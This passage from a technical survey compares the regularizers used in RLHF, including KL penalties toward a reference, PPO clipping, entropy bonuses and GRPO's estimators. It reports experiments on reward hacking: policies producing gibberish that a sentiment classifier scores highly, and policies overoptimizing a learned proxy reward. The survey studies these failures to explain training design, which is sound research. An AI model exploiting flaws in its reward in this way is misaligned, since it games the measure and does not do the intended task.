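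With resets, the penalty can be strong within each phase and the policy can still move far from its starting point over many phases. Huang and colleagues prove that several algorithms of this kind reach near-optimal reward, with resources that depend on the base model's original coverage. For the algorithms they analyse end to end, they assume that only the last layer of the model learns. "Optimal" here means highest reward, so resets help if G is a rare correct proof, but if G is a flaw in the reward model, the loss of coverage happened to make the policy less likely to find it.

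### References that follow the learner

A moving average changes the reference continuously. Suppose that each update solves the penalized objective exactly, and that the reference then moves a fraction κ of the way toward the learner, measured in log-probabilities. The learner is always 1/β ahead of the reference in its weight on the reward, so each update moves the reference forward by κ/β. After k such moves, the learner's weight on the reward is

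w = (1 + κk)/β.

If κ is 0, this is a fixed-prior penalty, and if κ is 1, the reference resets after every update. For values in between, w still grows without limit, but more slowly. With β = 1 and κ = 0.01, G catches up with B after about 700 updates. An average that seems almost stationary over a few dozen updates can therefore still act as a limit on how fast the policy changes. Hilton and colleagues used an average of recent weights this way, as PPO's proximal policy.

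The formula is only approximate for real systems, which average network weights, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the formula. If training settles at some policy, the average converges to that policy. The penalty's gradient is then zero, so the reward's gradient must be zero too. Training therefore can't settle at a policy that gives up reward to stay near the pretrained model.

Elastic Reset, a 2023 method that Ackermann and colleagues describe, also uses a moving average, but it preserves the pretrained model's influence indefinitely, even though its formula contains no penalty toward that model. It periodically replaces the learner with the average of its recent parameters, then restarts the average from the pretrained model, so every cycle mixes some of that model back in. If the average still has half its weight on the pretrained model when a cycle ends, then in the idealized setting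 the weight on the reward at the start of a cycle never exceeds what the learner gains in one cycle.

Ma and colleagues' refiner is harder to classify. They worry that a limit centred on the original model can keep the learner from reaching a better policy, because convergence proofs for methods such as PPO require a neighbourhood around the current policy. They instead give each of the learner's responses to the frozen original model, which is instructed to copy the response if it is sound and otherwise correct it as little as possible. The learner then trains on the refiner's output. They call the refiner a "moving anchor" because its output stays close to whatever the learner now writes.

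The frozen model's judgement shapes the corrections, as it would under a fixed prior, but the method keeps only corrections that earn a higher reward than the original response. A policy already at the maximum reward gets no corrections, so the term can't pull it away. For G, the refiner might well turn the garbled string into readable text, but the reward model would score the result lower and the filter would discard it. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, reward and distance from the original model both kept rising with the refiner, while training without any constraint collapsed. The refiner can evidently stabilize training, but it offers little protection against an incorrect reward.

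### Mirror descent and dual averaging

Neu and colleagues place step limits and entropy bonuses in a common mathematical framework. They identify them with two standard methods from convex optimization. In mirror descent, each update stays near the last policy:

π_(k+1) maximizes R(π) − (1/η) D(π||π_k).

Here R(π) is the long-run average reward per step, and D is the KL divergence between the two policies' choices, averaged over the situations that π visits. In dual averaging, the anchor stays put and the regularizer weakens:

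π_(k+1) maximizes R(π) + (1/η_k) H(π), with η_k increasing.

With one prompt, known rewards and a uniform starting policy, mirror descent and dual averaging can produce exactly the same sequence of policies. After k updates, mirror descent gives a policy proportional to exp(kηr), and dual averaging gives the same policy if η_k = kη. An entropy bonus whose weight fades to zero therefore ends at the same policy as a trust region, and so does a fixed-prior penalty whose β fades to zero. Classifying a regularizer requires knowing both its anchor and whether its weight lasts.

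Finding the best policy over many steps is a non-convex problem in the policy's probabilities, because early choices affect which situations come later. Neu and colleagues instead optimize over how often each situation-action pair occurs. They prove that the problem with the entropy term is convex in those variables, so it has no inferior local optima.

TRPO approximates the mirror-descent update. It evaluates the current policy without regularization and ignores the effect of the new policy on which situations arise. With exact values, its update is

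π_(k+1)(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(ηA_k(s,a)).

Neu and colleagues recognized the exact form of TRPO as MDP-E, a 2009 algorithm for problems whose rewards change from round to round. Earlier work had shown that MDP-E's total loss relative to the best fixed policy grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so when the rewards stay the same, the average loss per round must shrink to zero. Each update also shifts probability toward better-than-average actions in every state, so the return never falls, and the latest policy must approach the optimum too. The original TRPO paper had claimed only steady improvement, which could in principle stall at a mediocre policy.

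They are less confident about A3C, the 2016 algorithm with an entropy bonus. Its exact update would be

π_(k+1)(a|s) ∝ exp(η_k A_k(s,a)).

A3C's policy formula no longer includes the previous policy, so it depends only on the latest advantages, whereas TRPO's reflects the sum of all the advantages so far, which smooths out changes. A3C's advantages are computed from the policy being replaced, so its objective changes at every iteration. Neu and colleagues believe that the algorithm may never converge, and that it could also stop at a bad local optimum because its objective isn't convex. They don't prove that it fails. Optimizing the dual-averaging objective directly would avoid both problems.

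Shifting objectives are less of a concern for text. A response never returns to an earlier prefix, so with exact values and a constant η_k, the policy for the last token settles after one update, the policy for the token before it settles after the next, and so on back to the start. The policy can fail to settle only if situations recur, as in a game, or if it is a real network with shared weights and sampling errors.

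All these convergence results assume exact updates in a fully known environment. Neu and colleagues also tested the methods on an agent that had to learn about its environment, a small grid world with rewards of 5, 50 and 200 at increasing distances from the start. Hitting a wall carried a penalty of 0.1, and moves failed 10% of the time. The agent collected 500 samples in each of 500 iterations and used them to estimate how the world worked. They ran each method 20 times at every value of η.

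With very strong regularization, no method reached even the middle reward. With very weak regularization, all of them settled on the middle reward too early. At intermediate strengths, the mirror-descent and dual-averaging methods sometimes found the path to 200, and dual averaging did slightly better. The method with a fixed uniform reference and a fixed η did not find the best policy at any setting.

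Neu and colleagues conclude that fixing both the reference and the regularization strength is a bad choice. Dual averaging succeeded with the same uniform reference by weakening the regularization, so the fixed reference alone did not cause the failure. The result is weak evidence about pretrained references, because a uniform policy contains no information about the maze. A reference that already favoured the right path could have helped the agent find the largest reward, even at constant strength.

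## The three terms in one RLHF training step

A single PPO training step can include all three regularizers. It then uses probabilities from three versions of the model: the network being trained (π), the policy that generated the current batch of responses (π_old), and the frozen reference (ρ). At the start of a run, all three are usually copies of one supervised model, which may be why people often confuse them.

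With the step limit written as a constraint, as in TRPO, the problem is

maximize E[u A] − β KL(π||ρ) + τ H(π), subject to KL(π_old||π) ≤ δ,

where A is the advantage and u = π/π_old is PPO's probability ratio. *From Estimation to Optimization*, a blog post about the KL terms in RLHF, sets out this problem without the entropy bonus and points out a difficulty. The first average runs over responses from π_old, which the trainer has. But KL(π||ρ) is an average over responses from π, and once π has changed, the batch no longer represents it. PPO and GRPO handle this differently.

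### PPO: the penalty in the reward

In PPO, the fixed-prior penalty usually goes into the reward. First π_old writes a response, and the system stores the probability of each token. The system then runs the reference model on the same text to get its probabilities, and the reward model scores the finished response. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, give the standard way to combine these into a reward for each token:

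r′_t = (r(y) if t is the last token, otherwise 0) − β log(π_old(y_t|s_t)/ρ(y_t|s_t)).

Here y_t is the token at position t, and s_t is the prompt plus the text before it. With the help of a second network that predicts future reward, the trainer converts these rewards into an advantage A_t for each token. It then adjusts π to maximize the batch average of

min(u_t A_t, clip(u_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_t) + τ H(π(·|s_t)).

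The penalty toward ρ does not appear in this line because A_t already includes it. During the passes over the batch, only u_t and the entropy change. Afterwards, π becomes the new π_old, and ρ stays the same.

Exact updates on one prompt show what each term contributes. Replace clipping with a penalty of weight c on distance from the previous policy π_k, so that each update maximizes

E[r] − β KL(π||ρ) + τ H(π) − c KL(π||π_k).

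Setting the derivative to zero, as for the tilted distribution, gives

log π_(k+1) = (1 − m) log π* + m log π_k + constant, with m = c/(β + τ + c),

where π*(y) is proportional to exp((r(y) + β log ρ(y))/(β + τ)). The destination π* depends on β, τ and ρ. The weight c affects only m, the share of the remaining distance that an update leaves uncovered.

For the four responses at β = 1 and τ = 0.1, π* is about (0.416, 0.550, 0.033, 0.0009). Even this small entropy bonus nearly doubles the probability of the garbled string G compared with the fixed-prior penalty alone. At c = 9.9, each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap to π* in log-odds, so 22 updates close about 90% of the initial gap. Doubling c roughly doubles the number of updates needed but does not change π*.

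### One token

Suppose the response contains a token with probability 0.20 under ρ and 0.40 under π_old. After some updates on the batch, its probability under π is 0.44.

| Quantity | π (in training) | π_old (sampler) | ρ (frozen) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO ratio, π/π_old | 0.44 | 0.40 | not used | 1.10 |
| Penalty in PPO's reward, log(π_old/ρ) | not used | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 |
| GRPO's divergence estimate | 0.44 | not used | 0.20 | 0.243 |
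| Entropy | all next-token probabilities | not used | not used | depends on the other tokens |

With ε = 0.2, the ratio of 1.10 is inside the clipping range. If the token's advantage is positive, the token keeps contributing to the gradient until π passes 0.48.

At β = 0.1, the fixed-prior penalty reduces the token's reward by 0.069. This amount stays the same for every pass over this batch, even though π has already moved from 0.40 to 0.44. If the same token appears in the same context in the next batch, and π_old is 0.44 by then, the log-ratio will be ln(0.44/0.20), or 0.788.

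These three probabilities don't determine the entropy. The entropy is 0.69 nats if the remaining 0.56 of π's probability is all on one other token, and 4.55 nats if it is spread evenly over a thousand others. An exact entropy bonus therefore requires the whole next-token distribution at every position, while the ratio and the penalty require only the probability of the token sampled from π_old.

### GRPO: the penalty in the loss

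In GRPO, the reward stays as it is, and the trainer subtracts β times an estimate of the divergence directly from the objective. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the TRL training library, gives the estimate for each token as

ρ/π − log(ρ/π) − 1.

For the token above, that is 0.455 + 0.788 − 1 = 0.243. Researchers call this estimator K3 and the plain log-ratio, log(π/ρ), K1. K1 is 0.788 for this token. The two estimators can differ on a single token, but they have the same average under π. Suppose only one other token is possible, with a probability of 0.80 under ρ and 0.56 under π. Its K1 is −0.357 and its K3 is 0.072. Weighting each token by its probability under π gives an average of 0.147 for both estimators, which is exactly KL(π||ρ). K3's advantages are that it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

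However, training uses the gradient of the estimate, and an accurate estimate can have the wrong gradient. The correct gradient of KL(π||ρ) weights each sampled token by log(π/ρ), which is 0.788 for this token. Differentiating K3 instead gives a weight of 1 − ρ/π, or 0.545.

The gap is much larger for a token that is far more likely under π than under ρ. If G were a single token with a probability of 0.5 under π and 0.0001 under ρ, the correct weight would be 8.5, while K3's would be just under 1. K3's weight can never exceed 1, so the pull back toward ρ barely strengthens as the policy learns an exploit.

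K3 has the opposite problem when π has made a token much less likely. If ρ gives the token a probability of 0.5 and π gives it 0.001, the correct weight is −6.2 and K3's is −499. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report for a large open model, highlights this case when explaining why the model's developers changed the estimator.

K3's gradient does match a divergence, but in the other direction. If the samples come from π, averaging its weights gives

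Σ π (1 − ρ/π) ∇log π = −Σ ρ ∇log π,

because Σ π ∇log π is zero. The right-hand side is the gradient of KL(ρ||π). As the previous section showed, that divergence is a much weaker defence against G. Moving the penalty from the reward to the loss can therefore change which policy is best, even though β and ρ stay the same and the reported divergence is correct on average.

In longer responses, placement also determines whether a token is penalized for divergence that comes after it. Suppose π and ρ agree on the first token, but π's usual continuation then diverges from ρ's by 2 nats. If the penalty is in the reward, the first token's advantage includes the later penalty of 2β, so the policy can learn to avoid that token. If the penalty is in the loss, each token is penalized only for its own divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the full gradient has one part for each placement,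 so using only one placement generally gives the wrong gradient. K1 in the reward is an exception because the missing part averages to zero.

K1 doesn't work as a penalty in the loss because its gradient, ∇log π, doesn't contain ρ and averages to zero over samples from π. The logged KL value would look sensible while the penalty added only noise. K2, which is half the squared log-ratio, is a biased estimate of the divergence, but *From Estimation to Optimization* explains that as a loss it has the same gradient as K1 in the reward. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports K3's value and uses K2's gradient to get the advantages of both.

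### Correcting the estimate

GRPO samples from π_old, which differs from π after the first update. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the KL term should be multiplied by the importance weight π/π_old, which the original GRPO formula leaves out. For the example token, the weight is 1.10, so the corrected estimate is 1.10 × 0.243 = 0.267.

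The correction also repairs the gradient. By the product rule, differentiating (π/π_old) × K3 gives a token weight of

(π/π_old) × (K3 + 1 − ρ/π) = (π/π_old) × log(π/ρ),

which is the correct weight adjusted for the sampling. This matters even on the first update, when π/π_old equals 1. At that point π is 0.40, and the uncorrected gradient has a weight of 0.5, while the corrected one has 0.693. The DeepSeek-V3.2 developers adopted this correction. It fixes each token's own divergence but doesn't credit earlier tokens for the divergence that comes later.

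*A Comedy of Estimators* reports training runs with K1 and K3, each placed in the reward and in the loss, using 7- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models on mathematics. K1 in the reward, the only one of the four with an unbiased gradient on fresh samples, was stable and did better on mathematics and on tasks outside the training domain. K1 in the loss was unstable, and K3 in the reward collapsed. K3 in the loss, the usual GRPO choice, was stable despite its bias. This stability is weaker evidence for RLHF, because an automatic check of mathematical answers gives the policy little opportunity to learn something like G.

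Rane and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model against a learned reward using PPO and GRPO, with the KL penalty in the reward for PPO and in the loss for GRPO. The GRPO policies moved much further from π_old than the PPO policies, and replacing the clip with a smoother rule did not consistently reduce the movement. The placement of the penalty might have contributed to this difference, but the two algorithms also computed advantages differently, and GRPO used only two responses per prompt.

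### How the terms interact

The placement of the KL penalty also matters once the clip takes effect. In PPO, if a token's advantage is positive and its ratio exceeds 1.2, its whole policy term has zero gradient, including the part that comes from the fixed-prior penalty. In GRPO, the KL term is outside the clip, so it still moves the token's probability toward its value under ρ when the reward term has no gradient. This can bring the ratio back into range.

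The effective strength of β can also vary between prompts. GRPO usually divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation but does not scale the KL term. If one attempt in eight passes a pass-or-fail check, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so dividing by it roughly triples the reward, and β = 0.1 has the same effect as 0.033 would without the scaling. If four of the eight pass, it has the same effect as 0.05. The KL penalty is therefore weaker relative to the reward on hard or very easy prompts than on prompts the model solves half the time. TRL has an option to turn the scaling off.

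### The first gradient step

The step limit and the fixed-prior penalty are easiest to tell apart at the first gradient step on a fresh batch. The trainer has not changed the network yet, so π = π_old and every ratio is 1. KL(π_old||π) is zero, and its gradient is also zero because zero is its minimum.

The fixed-prior penalty is generally not at its minimum when π equals π_old. For the example token, both are 0.40 and ρ is 0.20, so the log-ratio log(π/ρ) is 0.693 and the penalty affects the step's first update. At the start of the run, however, π also equals ρ, so the penalty is at its minimum.

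| Moment | Clipping | Fixed-prior penalty | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step of the run | No effect | No gradient, since π = ρ | Acts |
| First step on a later batch | No effect | Acts | Acts |
| Later steps on the same batch | Acts on tokens outside the range | Acts | Acts |

If the trainer makes only one update per batch, clipping has no effect because there are no later steps. Changing ε from 0.2 to 0.01 would make no difference, though changing β still would. One update per batch is TRL's default, and Hugging Face notes that the clipped objective then reduces to the unclipped one. TRL computes the ratio as the current probability divided by a copy of itself that is treated as a constant. The ratio therefore always equals 1, but differentiating the objective still gives the ordinary policy gradient.

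In that case the learning rate and the optimizer determine how far the policy moves. TRPO can still limit a single update, because it uses the curvature of the divergence, which isn't zero at π_old. If a trainer splits a batch into several minibatches and updates the network after each one, clipping can act from the second minibatch onward.

The argument also assumes that the stored probabilities match the network's at the start of the step. Stale data and the mismatch between generation and training software can make this false. DeepSeek-V3.2's π_old is the probability that the generation software returned, so its ratios can differ from 1 even at the start of the step. Its developers also exclude a response with a negative advantage from the update if the policy has diverged too far from the one that sampled it. TRL instead handles the mismatch with a separate importance weight, which it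 caps by default.

### One name for different anchors

Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the KL penalty toward the frozen reference "the trust region of RLHF". The next section introduces PPO's ratio, which has π_old in the denominator, and the clip that limits it. A reader could easily conclude that the penalty and the clip do the same job, or that one makes the other unnecessary.

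The opposite mistake is to call π_old the reference policy. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026) describes PPO as limiting deviation from "the reference policy", but the ratio it gives compares the learner with the policy at the start of the update. Hugging Face's page likewise says that clipping prevents large deviations from the reference policy, directly below a formula with separate symbols for π_old and the reference. The same page sets β to zero by default, which removes the penalty toward the reference. Clipping also has no effect under the default settings, even though the introduction says that the GRPO objective keeps the model close to the reference.

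Notation can also mislead. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) write the frozen pretrained model as π_θold. This is consistent within their paper, because they define the symbol and use an algorithm without PPO's ratio. But if a programmer copied the formula into PPO code where "old" meant the sampling policy, the penalty in the reward would become log(π_old/π_old), which is zero for every token.

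Results from Vassoyan and colleagues show why the anchor matters. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. Success depended on a few tokens where the model had to depart from what it had learned in pretraining. With the standard penalty, the probability of getting these tokens right often fell back to its initial level. A penalty with a fixed anchor would be expected to cause this, but not one whose anchor moves with the model. When they weakened the penalty wherever the pretrained model was uncertain, the model learned the correct tokens and retained them.

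Zhang and colleagues deliberately use "reference policy" to mean either the previous policy or a fixed supervised model. This is reasonable in their derivations because the gradient at a single step has the same form for any reference policy held constant during that step.

### Two kinds of trust

Still, there is a good argument for calling the fixed-prior penalty a trust region. A trust region is a set of policies for which the trainer can rely on some estimate, and RLHF uses at least two such estimates. In TRPO, the estimate is the surrogate objective, which predicts how a change in the policy will affect the reward. Qi and colleagues explain the constraint as a way to keep the policy where that estimate is valid.

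The other estimate is the learned reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the reference penalty a trust-region penalty and says its statistical purpose is to keep the policy near the region where the reward model was trained. In this sense, trust depends on whether the reward model was trained on enough similar responses to score them accurately.

The local estimate can be reliable even where the learned reward is not. After eight of the exact step-limited updates described earlier, the policy answers G about half the time. A fresh batch of a thousand responses would contain about 500 copies of G, so the trainer could estimate very accurately how a small change in G's probability would affect the learned reward, even though that reward is still wrong about G.

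This also explains why the trust region's anchor should move with each batch, while the KL penalty's reference usually should not. A fresh batch renews the local estimate around the current policy, but improving the reward model would take new human comparisons of the responses the policy now writes. Bista notes that production systems often do update their preference data and reward models repeatedly. Such an update is a good reason to move the reference too, a reason that a reset on a fixed schedule lacks.

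Even so, distance from ρ is only a rough guide to where the reward model is accurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the rejected responses in preference data may come from an earlier checkpoint, an adversarial generator or human writers. The reward model may therefore have learned most about responses that ρ rarely produces.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) accepts the name on mathematical grounds, since with a suitable weight the penalty is the Lagrangian form of a limit on distance from the reference. But it calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge", because limiting how far the policy moves reduces the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the reward. When an automatic correctness check replaces the reward model, there is no reward-model training data for the policy to drift away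 from. The penalty is then justified more by other benefits, such as preserving abilities that the check does not measure.

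## Experiments that remove or swap a regularizer

If the algebra holds for real networks, a policy trained without the fixed-prior penalty should drift toward whatever scores highest under the learned reward, and neither a trust region nor an entropy bonus should bring it back to ordinary text. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction since 2019. Most of the experiments change more than one thing, so interpreting them requires knowing which terms stayed in place.

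### High scores for gibberish

The earliest test comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the first project to apply the penalty to human preferences. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to continue book excerpts in a positive tone. For a controlled version of the task, they used a mock reward, the log-odds of positive sentiment according to a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. They trained the policy to write 24 tokens after each excerpt, using PPO with mostly default settings, which include clipping.

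They then removed the penalty toward ρ and trained one policy without a replacement and another with an entropy bonus targeting 30 nats. Both reached a mean score of about +8.0, or 99.97% positive, and wrote gibberish. The policy without the bonus produced the same string ("These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily") in all six printed samples, which follow three different story openings. The policy with the bonus rearranged a small set of words and phrases such as "Love this ride instantly".

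If the target applies to a whole continuation, 30 nats is the entropy of about ten trillion equally likely strings. That is a lot of variety, but the bonus doesn't favor readable strings among the roughly 10¹¹³ possible strings of 24 tokens. Clipping didn't prevent the outcome either. The evidence is a few samples under one reward, with no human ratings, though the result is so extreme that ratings would hardly change the conclusion.

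It is less clear what the penalty was protecting against. Ziegler and colleagues gave it three purposes: it acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and in the style tasks it is part of the task definition, because raters judged only style and the penalty was supposed to keep the text coherent and on topic. The experiment shows that the penalty does more than act as an entropy bonus. It doesn't separate the other two purposes, since a sentiment classifier may be wrong about gibberish or may simply not measure fluency.

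In their summarization experiments, Ziegler and colleagues kept the penalty and compared a reward model trained only on the original model's summaries with one retrained during the run on new summaries from the policy. With 60,000 labels each, raters preferred the policy with the updated reward model 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. On the style tasks, updating made no difference. The penalty therefore didn't always serve its second purpose of keeping the policy where the original reward model was good enough, although they warn that training runs varied considerably.

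### Choosing a distance instead of a weight

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from ρ, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target distance and adjusted β after each batch:

β_next = β × (1 + 0.1 e), where e = (KL(π||ρ) − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2.

β rises when the policy is too far from ρ and falls when it is too close. The targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. Each adjustment changes β by at most 2%, so halving it takes at least 34 batches.

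This controller resembles PPO's adaptive penalty, but PPO's penalty targets distance from the previous policy. Here clipping limited the updates, while the controller set the total distance from the pretrained model, in effect turning the fixed-prior penalty into a limit on that distance.

Ziegler and colleagues also estimated the reward of the ideal tilted distribution at each distance by reweighting samples from ρ. After two million continuations, the length of their main runs, PPO still earned noticeably less reward than the tilted distribution at the same distance. Longer training closed most of the gap. The tilted distribution was therefore a good description of what training was approaching, though the main runs ended before reaching it.

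### Fluent text with the wrong aim

A bug in the same project showed what the prior does when the reward is completely wrong. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, which would usually have produced incoherent text, presumably because the penalty was part of the reward and the reversal would have encouraged distance from ρ. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy sought low ratings while staying close to natural language.

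Raters were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers describe the output as "not gibberish but maximally bad". They were asleep during the run, so they discovered the problem only after training had finished.

The formula predicts this result, since reversing the reward makes the optimum proportional to ρ(y) exp(−r(y)/β). For the four responses at β = 0.1, this gives more than 99.9% of the probability to C, the ordinary response with the lowest reward, and almost none to the garbled string G. The prior preserved fluency, but it contains no information about whether the reward has the correct sign.

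### Training without the penalty under LoRA

The penalty became a standard part of RLHF, and for several years most practitioners treated it as necessary. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) questioned this for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves memory and compute by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices. They trained about 0.2% as many parameters as there are in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using PPO and a reward model fitted to human preferences. They kept clipping on throughout and varied only the penalty in the reward, with β = 0.02, running each version three times.

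The table shows how often a pool of language models, used in place of human judges, preferred the trained model's answers to those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Before reinforcement learning, the figure was 37.0%.

| Penalty toward ρ | Win rate after 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| K1, the plain log-ratio | 46.7 |
| K1 with negative values set to zero | 47.5 |
| K2, half the squared log-ratio | 47.1 |
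| K3 | 49.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 49.8 |
| None | 48.2 |
| None, with heavier dropout | 48.4 |

Dropping the penalty did not visibly lower the win rate, but the differences are small. With 805 test instructions, the choice of instructions alone could easily shift a win rate by a point or two.

The K3 row is also not quite what it seems. K3 has the right average as an estimate of KL(π||ρ), but inside the reward it produces a different gradient. Averaging K3 × ∇log π over the policy's samples gives

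∇KL(π||ρ) − ∇KL(ρ||π).

The trainer therefore penalizes one divergence and rewards the other. Near ρ the two are almost equal, so they nearly cancel. This fits Sun and colleagues' observation that the true divergence grew faster with K3, or with no penalty, than with K1 or K2. The 49.0% is probably better read as another result for weak regularization than as evidence for a better penalty.

By step 180, the divergence from ρ was about six times as large for the policy without a penalty as for the policy with K1. Across all versions, win rates rose with distance from ρ, peaked at roughly 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, then dropped. Sun and colleagues reported their main results at step 100, when most versions had levelled off, so early stopping helped the unpenalized policy. They also tried rewarding distance from ρ instead of penalizing it. The learned reward stopped rising steadily once the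 divergence passed about 0.16 nats per token.

They attribute the good result without a penalty to LoRA, which is itself a regularizer because most of the pretrained weights can't change. Training the full model without a penalty would test this, but they lacked the hardware. Short runs and clipping could equally explain the result. The win rate also didn't capture a small drop in factual accuracy. When the models wrote biographies, 38.4% of the factual claims were correct without the penalty, compared with 39.4% with it. The policy without the penalty also wrote longer biographies, averaging 218 tokens compared with 171.

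### Is the penalty just early stopping?

A year earlier, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had raised a more basic doubt about whether the penalty improves the policy at all, beyond limiting how far it moves. They used the same kind of test as the reference-reset experiments, with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They optimized policies against smaller proxy reward models trained on the gold model's preferences and measured how the gold reward changed.

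The gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Writing d for the square root of KL(π||ρ), the curve for reinforcement learning was

gold reward = d (a − b log d),

with constants a and b that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. For reinforcement learning, a hardly changed with the size of the proxy, while b fell as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy allowed the policy to move further before the gold reward declined.

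Most of these runs used PPO with no penalty toward ρ. In one set, Gao and colleagues added the penalty at various strengths, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward at a given distance from ρ was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, an effect they compare to early stopping.

This result is a strong reason to doubt that the distinction between penalties and step limits matters much in practice. If only distance from ρ matters, a team can omit the fixed-prior penalty, monitor the divergence and stop training before it grows too large. The exact one-prompt analysis also predicts the result, because at equal distance from ρ the two methods produce the same policy and therefore the same gold reward. Choosing a stopping time requires an outside check of quality, but so does choosing β, so the penalty's main practical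 advantage is that training for too long need not ruin the policy.

At a given distance from ρ, the penalized runs earned more proxy reward but no more gold reward. One likely reason is that the tilted distribution earns the most proxy reward of all policies at the same distance. A penalty that brings the policy closer to that distribution may help it gain proxy reward more efficiently, including by exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments because it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

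They caution that the finding may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. All the runs used PPO, which already slows the drift from ρ by limiting each update, so the experiment compared a step limit alone with a step limit plus a fixed prior. They say they do not know why PPO's indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. The later experiments with reference resets also found differences in gold reward that penalty strength could not explain, which suggests that the path a policy takes during training can matter as well as how far it moves.

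Distance is also a poor measure for comparing different methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its divergence from that model is log n − (n−1)/n, which is only 5.9 nats even at n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverged far more for the same improvement. They point out that a change unrelated to reward can increase the divergence without helping or hurting, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

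*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall without PPO, in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. DPO's objective has a fixed prior but no limit on distance from a previous policy, so the decline can occur without PPO's step limits, and a fixed prior doesn't prevent it when β is too small. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between distance and quality but did not prevent the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect, which leaves trainers with little guidance on how far a given dataset allows the policy to move.

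### Reasoning models with β = 0

When automatic checks replaced learned rewards in much of post-training, many developers dropped the KL penalty toward ρ. DAPO, a widely used 2025 variant of GRPO, omits it but keeps the clip, with a higher upper limit. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) describes training without the penalty (β = 0) as one common approach for tasks with verifiable answers, and cites several large projects that reported better results without it.

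Their own experiments trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 or 4 billion parameters on mathematics. They used one update per batch, so ratio clipping could not have had any effect. With a correctness reward and no penalty, training stayed stable for 500 steps on the smaller models and 1,000 on the larger one.

They also tried the log-prior, log ρ(y), as the entire reward. This is one half of the KL penalty without the entropy half, so the best policy always gives the pretrained model's single most likely response. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the percentages correct on the MATH-500 test were:

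| Reward | Early-stopped checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, no penalty | 66.8 | 66.9 |
| Log-prior | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| Log-prior, ignoring the end-of-text token | 63.1 | 60.0 |

Every additional token lowers the log-probability of a text, so the log-prior favours very short responses. When Mittal and colleagues removed the model's control over length, most of the collapse disappeared. A reward based only on the pretrained model's probabilities can therefore destroy the model's abilities if nothing preserves the spread of its distribution.

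A further experiment combined the correctness reward with a KL penalty and varied β. Lower values gave higher and more stable scores on MATH-500, which favours dropping the penalty. However, the reference was a sharpened version of the pretrained model, with its probabilities raised to a power to make likely responses even more likely, and training toward this reference alone was unstable. A larger β may therefore have done worse because of the reference rather than the penalty.

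The best evidence on the other side comes from Ma and colleagues, who used one of the same base models, the 3-billion-parameter Llama. They trained it with PPO, including the clip, on dialogue with a learned reward and on programming with a reward based on whether the code compiled and passed tests. On both tasks, the policy without a penalty improved at first, but then its reward dropped suddenly as its divergence from ρ rose sharply. The policy with a fixed-prior penalty stayed stable, but its divergence levelled off early and its reward stopped rising.

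The fall in training reward is a different failure from the one in the sentiment experiment, where the optimizer raised the reward but produced useless text. Exact step-limited updates can't cause such a fall, because each one raises the reward. The fixed prior apparently helped by preventing an imperfect optimizer from lowering the reward. A better step limit might have done the same, so the result doesn't show that the anchor had to be the pretrained model. Ma and colleagues were also testing these baselines against their own method.

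Mittal and colleagues' stable runs and Ma and colleagues' collapses don't contradict each other, because they differ in task, algorithm and updates per batch. *Scaling Up RL*, a study of prolonged reasoning training, kept a KL penalty for stability and reset the reference model when progress slowed. These results suggest that β = 0 works for many mathematics runs with frequent fresh data, but that other runs still need something to keep them stable.

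### Why a policy may stay close anyway

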